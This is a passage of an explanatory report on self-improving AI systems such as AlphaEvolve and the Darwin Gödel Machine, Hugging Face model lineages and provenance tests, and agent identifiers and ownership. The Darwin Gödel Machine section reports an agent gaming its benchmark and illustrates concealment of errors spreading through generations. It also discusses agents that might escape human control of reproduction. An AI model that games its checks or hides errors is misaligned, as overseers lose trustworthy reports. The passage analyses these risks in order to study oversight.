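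AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so the third result means it helped train successors of the models it depends on. But a 1% saving is a weak feedback loop, and even cutting the routine's running time to zero would have saved no more than about 5%.

All these figures come from Google. The chip result is the easiest to trust, because engineers can check whether two circuits give the same outputs. They have no equally exact test for a scheduling rule, which must handle jobs nobody has seen yet, but AlphaEvolve's rule is short, readable code that they can debug.

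People may do more of the work than such results suggest. Google DeepMind found that it could set up most of its experiments on open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who left AlphaEvolve to generate the variants and spent many months correcting its constraints and rewards to find which would lead it to valid solutions.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was calling AlphaEvolve a "core component" of its infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs (*AlphaEvolve*, 2026). The system had found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

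### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that a user gives it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that evolves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI system that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests it.

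The code around a language model evolves, including its instructions, tools and working routine, while the model itself stays fixed. The first agent had only tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the software picks a parent agent from the archive. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a child. The software tests the child and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

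Agents with high scores are more likely to become parents, but agents that already have many children are less likely to. In a simplified version of the rule, the software would divide each agent's score by its number of children plus one. An agent with a score of 50% and four children would get a weight of 10. An agent with a score of 30% and no children would get a weight of 30, so it would be three times as likely to reproduce next despite its lower score.

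After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates an improvement, but the leading SWE-bench agents were tested on 200 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of only about 3.5 points. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task, with a model choosing the best.

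Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one comparison, the first agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents never improved the process of changing them. Scores rose early and soon levelled off. In another, the software kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. A search without an archive could have got stuck at either point.

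In one experiment, an agent raised its score without doing what the researchers meant the score to measure. To see how such a trick could spread, suppose a test counts error messages. One agent halves its errors and scores 50, while another hides every message and scores 100. If they have the same number of children, the second is twice as likely to be the next parent, and its descendants inherit the trick. Concealment would spread because of the score people chose, even though nobody chose concealment itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, self-modification could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations.

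Testing agents on tasks from outside the search can expose some of these tricks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The gain was much smaller in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the initial agent. This doesn't necessarily mean it had learned tricks, because Polyglot tasks mostly involve a single file and SWE-bench tasks may involve several. Such a test also wouldn't expose a trick that worked on both benchmarks.

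### Whether it is a step towards an ecosystem

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues think AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both move towards self-improving agents that build on their own successes. Boudry regards the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding because people set its benchmarks. Both sides define the two scenarios by who controls reproduction, so Boudry's claim can be tested by examining the system's parts.

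In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents wrote the variants, but researchers wrote the rules for choosing parents and for joining the archive, and the agents could not edit those rules. The researchers also chose the benchmarks, limited how long each agent could run, confined the agents to sandboxes, and did not use them for real software development. If the researchers had switched off the outer program, no agent could have reproduced. The 2025 system was therefore a breeder scenario, as Boudry says.

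However, his reason doesn't fully support his conclusion. People could write a benchmark and still lose control of reproduction, for instance if agents used it to choose which copies to launch on rented servers. Conversely, a researcher could let an AI system write all the tests while still approving every copy. Identifying who enforces the benchmark's standard, rather than just who wrote it, requires examining the rules and permissions for copying.

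Polyglot's developer mainly uses it to evaluate a coding assistant called Aider, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine it helped determine which agents would have descendants. Someone still decided to use it that way, but a person who writes a benchmark may have no idea that it will later be used to select agents.

The stronger argument for Müller and colleagues is the direction of the research. Zhang and colleagues suggested that future work could let agents modify the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and let the tasks change along with the agents. If agents could rewrite both the rules and the tasks, people would no longer decide which variants reproduce, although they could still stop the run. At first, this would be breeding by AI inside a sandbox. It would become an ecosystem if the agents could also obtain computing power and keep themselves running without permission.

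### Three candidate indicators

These systems suggest three measurements that a company could take.

The share of deployed components found by search would show how much of a working system came from automated variation. A company could track this by having engineers label the origin of each piece of code, circuit or prompt when they approve it. But a plain count, like a count of automated research tasks, gives every item equal weight. If search found 20 of a company's 10,000 components, the share is 0.2%, yet those 20 might account for 5% of the computing time. Gemini's multiplication routine was one small piece of software, but it took up about a twentieth of training. Google DeepMind's two announcements list successes but not the total number of components, so the share cannot be calculated from them. A rising share would not show that people had stopped selecting, since engineers may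 have written the evaluators and checked every result.

The share of evaluators that AI wrote is a closer measure of who selects. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates. A test that a person wrote rejects the 900 that do not work, and a test that AI wrote chooses 10 of the remaining 100. AI wrote half of the evaluators, and its test made only 9% of the rejections but determined which working programs survived. To measure how much this mattered, the company could have an engineer pick 10 of the same 100 without seeing the AI's choices. Two unrelated selections would share about one program by chance. If the engineer's and the AI's selections shared nine, their standards would be close.

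Counting the generations between human reviews would show how far a lineage can change before a person could intervene. A run can have fewer generations than iterations. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in 80 iterations, but if they had all been children of the first agent, they would have formed only one generation. Mistakes accumulate over generations. If each generation had an independent 1% chance of adding a lasting flaw that the tests missed, a lineage would have about a 10% chance of carrying at least one after ten generations and 55% after eighty. A review would reset the count only if the reviewer understood the changes and could undo them.

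### The 2026 successors

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Agents in the earlier system could not change the human-written procedure that turned test results into instructions about what to improve. A hyperagent combines the part that does tasks with the part that modifies agents, and it can rewrite both. The new system matched its predecessor's gains in coding and improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Agents developed ways to remember earlier results and track their performance, and these helped when the researchers moved them to a different task, grading mathematical solutions.

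Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluations fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. In a preliminary experiment, they let the system try to improve that rule. They say their results do not establish self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

Other researchers have changed the rule for choosing parents, but they designed the new rule themselves rather than handing it over to AI. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of clades, groups made up of an agent and all its descendants. A mediocre agent counts for more under this measure if its descendants do well, which resembles Harris's emphasis on the long-run growth of a lineage.

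Many of the other successors evolve a harness, which is the software and stored text around a fixed model. In Continual Harness, the self-revising agent that Rana and Singh used as their example, a separate model call rereads the record of what the agent did and writes the revisions. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that 62% of the agent's actions came from skills it had saved, on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how agents handle unfamiliar games. This percentage is a useful measure of inheritance because it shows how much of the agent's current behaviour depends on its own earlier work, but it does not show whether the saved skills were good. Karten names stricter checking of the evidence behind updates as the next step.

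Several successors also give AI or automated software more of the judging. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), one module proposes changes and another decides whether to adopt them. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) lets the criteria for diagnosing an agent's weaknesses change as the agent does, since old criteria may not cover its new mistakes. In *GUARD* (2026), an agent's review of its own work supplies the reward for each change, and the true measure of success is unavailable until adaptation ends. By the second indicator, GUARD is much further from human selection than AlphaEvolve in its ordinary form.

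*SelfSearch* (2026) shows why the indicators need to be separate. Its agents modify themselves for a set number of generations without any scores, following only broad directions about what to investigate. The software keeps every agent, and researchers evaluate them after the search ends. Each lineage has one self-improvement episode per generation, so no variant leaves more descendants than another. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero during the search, and all the change comes through transmission. AI-written evaluators are not involved, yet a lineage can change for many generations before anyone tests it.

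*Organon* (2026) gives its agent the most control over the search process. The agent can adapt the procedures for choosing parents, producing variants, evaluating them internally and deciding which survive. The software initially keeps the highest-scoring candidates, but the agent can revise that policy. It still works within a budget of attempts, so it has more control over the criteria than over the resources.

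| System | What judges changes during a run | What can happen between human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The user's evaluator, with a model's grades if the user wants them | A whole search, though engineers checked the chip code before using it |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding benchmarks | Up to 80 new agents, though researchers monitored the changes |
| Hyperagents | Fixed evaluations | A preset number of iterations |
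| Continual Harness | A model that rereads the agent's record | Repeated updates within one run |
| GUARD | The agent's review of its own work | Repeated rounds without the true measure of success |
| SelfSearch | No scores; agents use feedback from their tools and local checks | A preset number of generations |
| Organon | An evaluation procedure that the agent can adapt | A search up to the budget of attempts |

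The last column describes what each design allows, and a team could always review more often. On the first indicator, AlphaEvolve differs from the others because Google has put its results into production. The others have mainly produced benchmark results, which are weak evidence of how much of any company's software these systems have written.

More generations without review do not guarantee more capable agents. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) tested existing methods on a series of software tasks and found that agents lost much of what they had learned on earlier ones. *When the Critic Falls Behind* reports more lasting gains, including on tasks the agents had not seen, but it used a single agent framework and a fixed number of rounds. Forgetting would slow the accumulation of useful traits and could erase a safeguard that an earlier version had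 acquired. Anyone who counts generations should therefore also retest each new version on old tasks.

*Prime Agent* (2026) builds Continual Harness into an agent that records what triggered each change and what the change was supposed to do. An auditor could use this record to count the changes since the last human review and find the one that caused a problem. The agent's base instructions cannot change, and users can restore earlier versions of the rest.

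## Family trees of models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, records a model's parent only if the uploader declares it, whereas software that runs an evolutionary search records every program's parent. Most models on Hugging Face are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, or weights. People derive new models from them mainly by fine-tuning (continuing the training on new data), adding a small adapter, merging models, or quantizing (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory).

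Each model can have a model card, a page of documentation with a block of labels at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, one label lists the model or models the new one was made from. The site links the new model to its parent and infers which of the four methods the uploader used, unless the uploader specifies it. The documentation describes no check that the named parent is the real one.

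### How closely relatives resemble each other

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the labels of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the declared parents. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen children were fine-tuned and thirteen were quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Some lineages on the site were nearly 40 generations deep.

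To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues compared models' labels, giving more weight to rare terms. They used only fine-tuned models, so that each had a single parent. Models from the same family were much more alike than randomly paired models, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. Suppose a parent has 100 labels, and ten change at random in each of its two children. Each child differs from the parent in ten labels, while the siblings differ from each other in nearly twenty. If the same ten changes occur in both children, the siblings match exactly. Laufer and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes models quickly and in consistent directions.

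However, the comparison used descriptions of the models rather than their behaviour. Many software libraries add labels automatically when someone uploads a model, so two strangers who use the same library may produce matching labels. Sibling models with identical labels could still answer questions very differently.

### Selection, habit or choice

Laufer and colleagues use "drift" to mean a one-way tendency, although geneticists use it to mean random change. They found drifts in licences, languages and documentation, and suggested that environmental pressures such as market demand caused them. But they measured changes between parent and child models, which the Price equation counts as transmission. They did not measure whether models with a certain trait left more descendants.

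About 15% of child models had a different licence from their parent. Of these changes, 84% went in the same direction along a single ordering of licences, which starts with restrictive ones, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and ends mostly with ones that are permissive or require derivatives to stay open. Some of the changes may break the parent's terms. Gemma's licence requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement, but derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

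Laufer and colleagues think developers want openness more than they fear enforcement. Carelessness could also explain the change. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text those licences require. People who omit the text may not have thought much about the label either.

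The drift in languages looks more deliberate. Base models tend to be labeled with many languages, while their fine-tuned children are labeled with one or a few, usually including English. Someone who trains a model on English customer emails has good reason to label it only as English. But the model may still answer in French, so its language labels can change more than its ability to use those languages.

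On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that mention automatic generation, which suggests that people often accept whatever their software writes. Some of the gap may also arise because developers prefer to build on well-documented models. Parents would then have longer cards than most models, and their children's cards would look short by comparison even if documentation across the site stayed the same.

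| Drift | Likeliest source | What would point to selection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive to permissive licences | Uploaders' choice or carelessness | Permissively licensed models leave more descendants than similar restricted ones |
| Many languages to English | Developers' choice of data and customers | English-only models leave more descendants than similar multilingual ones |
| Long cards to short ones | Habit and software templates | Models with short cards leave more descendants |

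### Unequal copying in 2026

Some model families leave far more descendants than others. By summer 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models, while Google's had 82,506, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Qwen was gaining about 180 to 210 derivatives a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) says the report attributes Qwen's popularity to its frequent releases, range of sizes and permissive licence. If the licence helped, selection is pushing in the same direction as the drift. But the comparison covers only a few large families, so it can't separate the licence's effect from those of the other two advantages. This is also still artificial selection, because many people are choosing which models to build on.

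Counts of Qwen's descendants vary by source. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model tagged with the name is included. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Many descendants are just conversions. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Qwen's team published only 54. Such conversions help a model reach users but rarely lead to further models. They are often quantized, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that 99.41% of quantized models had no children.

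Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million public models in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* also reports this rise. According to The AI Wire, 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Hugging Face's spring report put the share with fewer than 200 at about half. Growth alone cannot explain the difference, because even if every model added since January had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have risen from half to only 59%. The two reports probably counted differently.

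None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and 13 date from 2022. So a model can stay in heavy use long after its developers have moved on to other work.

### Counting lineages that nobody answers for

A useful count of lineages without an accountable developer would cover those that people still use or extend but that nobody takes responsibility for any longer. If an accountable developer had to be able to recall every downloaded copy, the count would include almost every open-weight lineage and would not distinguish a well-maintained model from an abandoned one.

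Each part needs a cut-off. A family could count as active if it had at least 1,000 downloads in the past 90 days, or at least one new descendant. An owner could count as unreachable after failing to answer two messages over 30 days. The five families below are invented.

| Family | Downloads in 90 days | New descendants in 90 days | Original developer | Owner of the most downloaded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
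| A | 40,000 | 12 | Withdrew the original but still answers | Answers |
| B | 9,000 | 0 | Deleted the account | Does not answer |
| C | 150 | 3 | Does not answer | Does not answer |
| D | 25,000 | 0 | Deleted the account | Answers |
| E | 30 | 0 | Deleted the account | Does not answer |

The total ranges from one to four, depending on the definition:

| Counts as active | Counts as lacking an accountable developer | Families | Total |
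|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 downloads | Original developer deleted the account | B, D | 2 |
| 1,000 downloads | Original developer deleted the account, does not answer or withdrew the model | A, B, D | 3 |
| 1,000 downloads or a new descendant | Original developer deleted the account, does not answer or withdrew the model | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 1,000 downloads or a new descendant | Neither the original developer nor the current owner answers | B, C | 2 |
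| A new descendant | Neither the original developer nor the current owner answers | C | 1 |

Two of these definitions give a total of two, but not the same two families, so a published total would mean little without its definition. Requiring that neither party answers seems the most sensible rule, because although Family D has lost its original developer, somebody can still correct or withdraw the version that most people download. The time limit also matters. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a one-year limit would include many families that people had already abandoned.

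The closest real figure comes from Horwitz and colleagues, who found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others had named as a parent, or nearly 5%, were no longer on the site. One of these, a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, accounted for 3,038 broken references. A missing parent doesn't prove that nobody is accountable, since an accountable developer should withdraw a faulty model. But withdrawal does not remove the descendants, and Horwitz and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes reconstruct a deleted model's parameters.

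Nobody appears to have published a count of deleted accounts or unreachable owners. Hugging Face could produce one, since it can see which accounts have closed and could message the rest. But a reply may not identify the owner, because people can answer under a pseudonym. This matters more as individuals replace companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) compiled a history of 2.2 billion downloads. Hugging Face drew on that work in its spring report to estimate that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

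### What the records miss

Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models have a listed parent. Some have none because their developers trained them from scratch, but many uploaders leave the field empty. One missing link splits a lineage in two, and every model below the break appears to descend from a new original. In a survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both producers and users of models put undocumented parents among the worst obstacles to tracing lineages.

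The text of the model card can fill some of the gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that lists the models a card mentions, in order. The program found the right parent in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. People can also repair records by hand, as in *add base model metadata* (davanstrien), where a member of Hugging Face's staff proposed a missing link and the change was accepted. This works badly for abandoned models, because their owners are not there to approve corrections, so the gaps may be largest among the lineages an auditor wants to count.

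An uploader might also misstate a model's parent, by naming a famous model to attract attention or leaving out the real parent to hide a breach of its licence. Others re-upload a popular model unchanged, and each copy looks like a new original unless it names its source. Laufer and colleagues' trees also split some families that belong together, because developers often list the different sizes of a model as separate originals.

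Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they measure file retrieval. A company's test server might download the same model a thousand times a week without serving any customers, while another company might download it once and serve millions. Copies on private servers can also have descendants that never appear on Hugging Face. A count of active lineages based on public records could therefore be too high, because automated downloads make a dead lineage look active, or too low, because private lineages are missing.

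### Inferring parentage from the models themselves

Provenance tests don't rely on what uploaders declare. One kind compares parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a child stays numerically close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues measure the distance between two models as

$$D_{ij} = \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are lists of the models' parameters. Their method needs the parameters of only about 100 neurons from each model. To decide which of two close models is the parent, it uses upload dates, since 99.73% of declared parents appeared on the site before their children. It also assumes that exact duplicates and quantized models have no children.

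The ancestry of closely related models can still be hard to determine. If a developer trains five models from one parent with slightly different settings, those models may be more similar to each other than to the parent. If the developer instead saves one model at five points during training, each version is the parent of the next. In such a chain, versions with similar parameters also tend to have similar upload dates, and the method uses this pattern to distinguish the two cases.

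Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on three families, and it recovered the recorded parentage with an accuracy of 79% for Qwen, 80% for Llama and 85% for Stable Diffusion. An earlier method scored between 19% and 51%. Whole lineages are harder to recover than single links. If each link has an independent 80% chance of being right, a lineage of five links has about a 33% chance of being entirely right.

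Parameters are unavailable when a company offers a model only through an online service. For those cases, *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model was derived from another by checking whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. On benchmarks with over 600 models, the test found 80–90% of true derivations, and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models.

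A search of the whole site could produce many more false alarms, because most pairs of models are unrelated. Suppose a test finds 85% of a model's descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 100 of 10,000 models are descendants, the test would flag 85 descendants and 99 unrelated models, so more than half of the flagged models would be unrelated. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that limits false attributions to a chosen rate. The test can also identify several parents at once, which is necessary for merged models.

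A model trained on a rival model's answers may share none of the rival's weights, so comparing weights would not reveal the connection. Even a correct provenance test identifies only a model's parent. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model could use these tests to find descendants that may have inherited it, but repairs would still depend on the descendants' owners.

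## Agent identifiers, registries and cloud customer records

Unlike a model on Hugging Face, a running agent may have no page or account name, and thousands of agents can run on the same model for different people. To count the agents that nobody is responsible for, an investigator would have to tell running agents apart, find out who operates each one, and check that the operator still responds and can stop it. The last check matters because a record may name a business that has closed. If a shop closes but its credit card still works, its customer service agent could keep running for months under the shop's name.

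### What an identifier attaches to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. Instances of the same model need separate IDs because they can behave differently. For example, an attacker might hijack one customer's agent while the others work normally.

An ID in this scheme contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes such as documentation, past incidents, and links to any instances that the agent created or that created it. Deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users, would issue a new ID when a user starts a new chat and keep the old one when the user reopens a saved chat.

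In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents, some of them through other deployers. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The links would also keep an analyst from counting fifty agents in one scam as independent. But users can break the links by copying the text of one instance into a new one.

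The total also depends on how an instance is defined. Under this scheme, each regenerated reply is a new instance, so asking a chatbot to try again nine times adds nine to the count. A useful count would include only agents that can act through tools and have run for, say, at least a day.

An agent can have an identifier that isn't linked to any person or company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats making that link as a separate step, called identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. An ID can also carry certificates, which are claims that somebody vouches for, for example about which tools the agent can use.

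### Verification and revocation

A website that receives an ID needs to verify that it wasn't altered in transit, that the stated deployer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature identifies the issuer. The deployer could cryptographically bind the ID to each of its agent's outputs to stop a criminal from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. None of this guarantees that the attributes listed in the ID are correct. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, which describes the model.

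*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stricter check that treats the agent's program file as its identity and ties that identity to an operator who has passed a biometric test. Nobody could then secretly swap the code. However, an agent that rewrites its own code, as agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do, would presumably need a new identity after every change.

Voluntary certificates can attract less trustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

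The 2025 paper leaves open when an issuer should revoke a certificate. Revocation can warn other services to refuse an agent, but it does not switch off a program on its owner's computer. Expiring certificates would be more useful for counting. Suppose 10,000 expire in a month and owners renew 9,000. If websites keep receiving requests from 300 of the remaining 1,000 agents, those 300 are still running although nobody has renewed their certificates. An investigator would still have to contact the owners, because some will have forgotten to renew.

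People who run agents without a deployer have no obvious issuer of agent identifiers. The 2024 paper suggests a service like Let's Encrypt, which automates certificates for websites. Such a service could confirm that the same agent had returned, but it could not identify the owner without also checking people's identities.

### Standards work in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, outlines a NIST project to test how well existing identity standards work for agents. These standards include SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which could let administrators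 create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems.

Basic questions remained open, and Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They limited the first stage to agents inside organisations and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. That is a sensible place to begin, but organisations are already best placed to trace their own agents, so an investigator looking for agents without an owner would mostly need other sources.

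*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of them and now takes comments continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The project is still gathering advice, so it has not yet given companies a standard to follow.

*AI Identity* (2026) reports that standards bodies have mostly treated agents as running programs rather than as users. An agent can act differently each time it receives the same prompt, so its behaviour does not reliably identify it. A scheme called AIMS adds credentials that bind an agent to its human or corporate owner and leave an audit trail.

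### What agents disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as it stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system.

Websites would also have trouble recognising many of these agents. Seven of the 30 publish stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six use strings like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself.

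Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and some developers may do more than they document. The index covers products rather than running copies, and all 30 products have a known developer. Even ChatGPT Agent's signature lets a website identify only the product that sent the request, not the user who gave the instructions. Agents that individuals build at home are probably harder to identify than these products.

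### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days. The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each.

The number of registrations was a poor guide to the number of agents. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register accounts and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI system rather than a person with a script. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told the Associated Press he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If all of those were among the 1.5 million registrations, everyone else had an average of about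 29 each.

Most registered agents also did nothing visible. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) found in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* that 184,909 agents, about 12% of the 1.5 million registered, posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and later fell more than tenfold.

The number of owners doesn't measure the number of independent agents either. One person might run a dozen agents with different instructions, while another runs 88 identical ones and can switch them all off together. People can also open several owner accounts. The 17,000 figure is still more useful for accountability, because it approximates how many people an investigator would have to contact. But Wiz counted database entries and did not find out how many owners would have replied.

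It is also unclear how independent the active agents were. Owners write the files that set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules, so *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of activity, could not establish whether any given agent was autonomous or directed by a person.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish human-prompted posting from autonomous posting. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically four hours or longer. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, so Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 1 and 10.5 hours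 have the same average but give about 1.2.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 on the timing test, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human prompting. The rest were ambiguous. The test is indirect, because a person can schedule a script to post regularly and an agent can post irregularly when it reacts to events. Four accounts had written 32% of all comments.

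The security breach also roughly tested whether owners were paying attention. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. About three quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous disappeared from the data. Their owners may have tired of Moltbook, and the agents may have gone on working elsewhere. But a site that required owners to reconnect every month could report how many of its agents still had an attentive owner.

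Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March and praised its "always-on directory" of agents, as The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports. Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents at the time, but human creators had verified just under 200,000 of them through the social network X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. Most of the other 2.6 million were probably not running at all, so the gap is not a count of agents running without an owner.

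### What cloud companies know

A cloud company generally knows the name on each account, how the customer pays, where they log in from, and how many machines they use and for how long. It does not normally inspect what the programs do, so it may be unable to tell an agent from an ordinary web server. Companies that sell access to models can see more, because agents send them prompts. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few companies hold much of the relevant evidence. Even these companies cannot count agents by counting accounts, because one account may serve a single agent or a thousand.

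Customer-identification rules, often called know-your-customer rules, would add a verified identity. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. An investigator who had traced an agent to a rented machine could then learn which person or company had rented it. The rules would not reveal which of the customer's programs were agents, or whether the customer still supervised them. A provider could find out more by asking a random sample of customers to pause an agent within a day.

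Even verified records can lead to the wrong person or to nobody:

- **Resellers.** If a reseller buys computing power in bulk and divides it among 500 clients, the cloud company's records may show one customer. The rules would have to make resellers check their own clients as well.
- **Stolen accounts.** The records name the victim, who may have passed the identity check honestly. Wiz found that Moltbook users had shared OpenAI access keys in private messages, which the breach exposed. Anyone who copied a working key could have run an agent on somebody else's account.
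- **Home hardware.** OpenClaw runs on its owner's own computer, so a cloud company may have no record of the agent. If the agent calls a hosted model, the model's provider still does. If the owner has also downloaded an open-weight model, neither company has a record, and an investigator would have to look for traces at the websites the agent visits.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

An analyst could estimate the number of agents by applying capture-recapture to two independent logs of them. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

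Suppose that in one week a web security company records 400 unregistered agents and a payment company records 500, with 50 agents appearing in both logs. The payment company has recorded 50 of the security company's 400, or one in eight. If it also recorded one in eight of all unregistered agents, its 500 imply a total of 4,000:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 500}{50} = 4{,}000$$

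Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of agents in the two logs, and $m$ is the number in both. Together the logs contain 850 different agents, so the estimate implies another 3,150 that neither company recorded. The 95% confidence interval for the total, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 3,000 to 5,000.

The larger problem is that some agents are easier to see than others. The table gives two invented populations that would produce identical logs.

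| Population | Group | Agents | In the first log | In the second log | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 agents | Conspicuous | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| | Discreet | 6,000 | 200 | 300 | 10 |
| 1,600 agents | Mostly browse | 700 | 350 | 50 | 25 |
| | Mostly buy | 900 | 50 | 450 | 25 |

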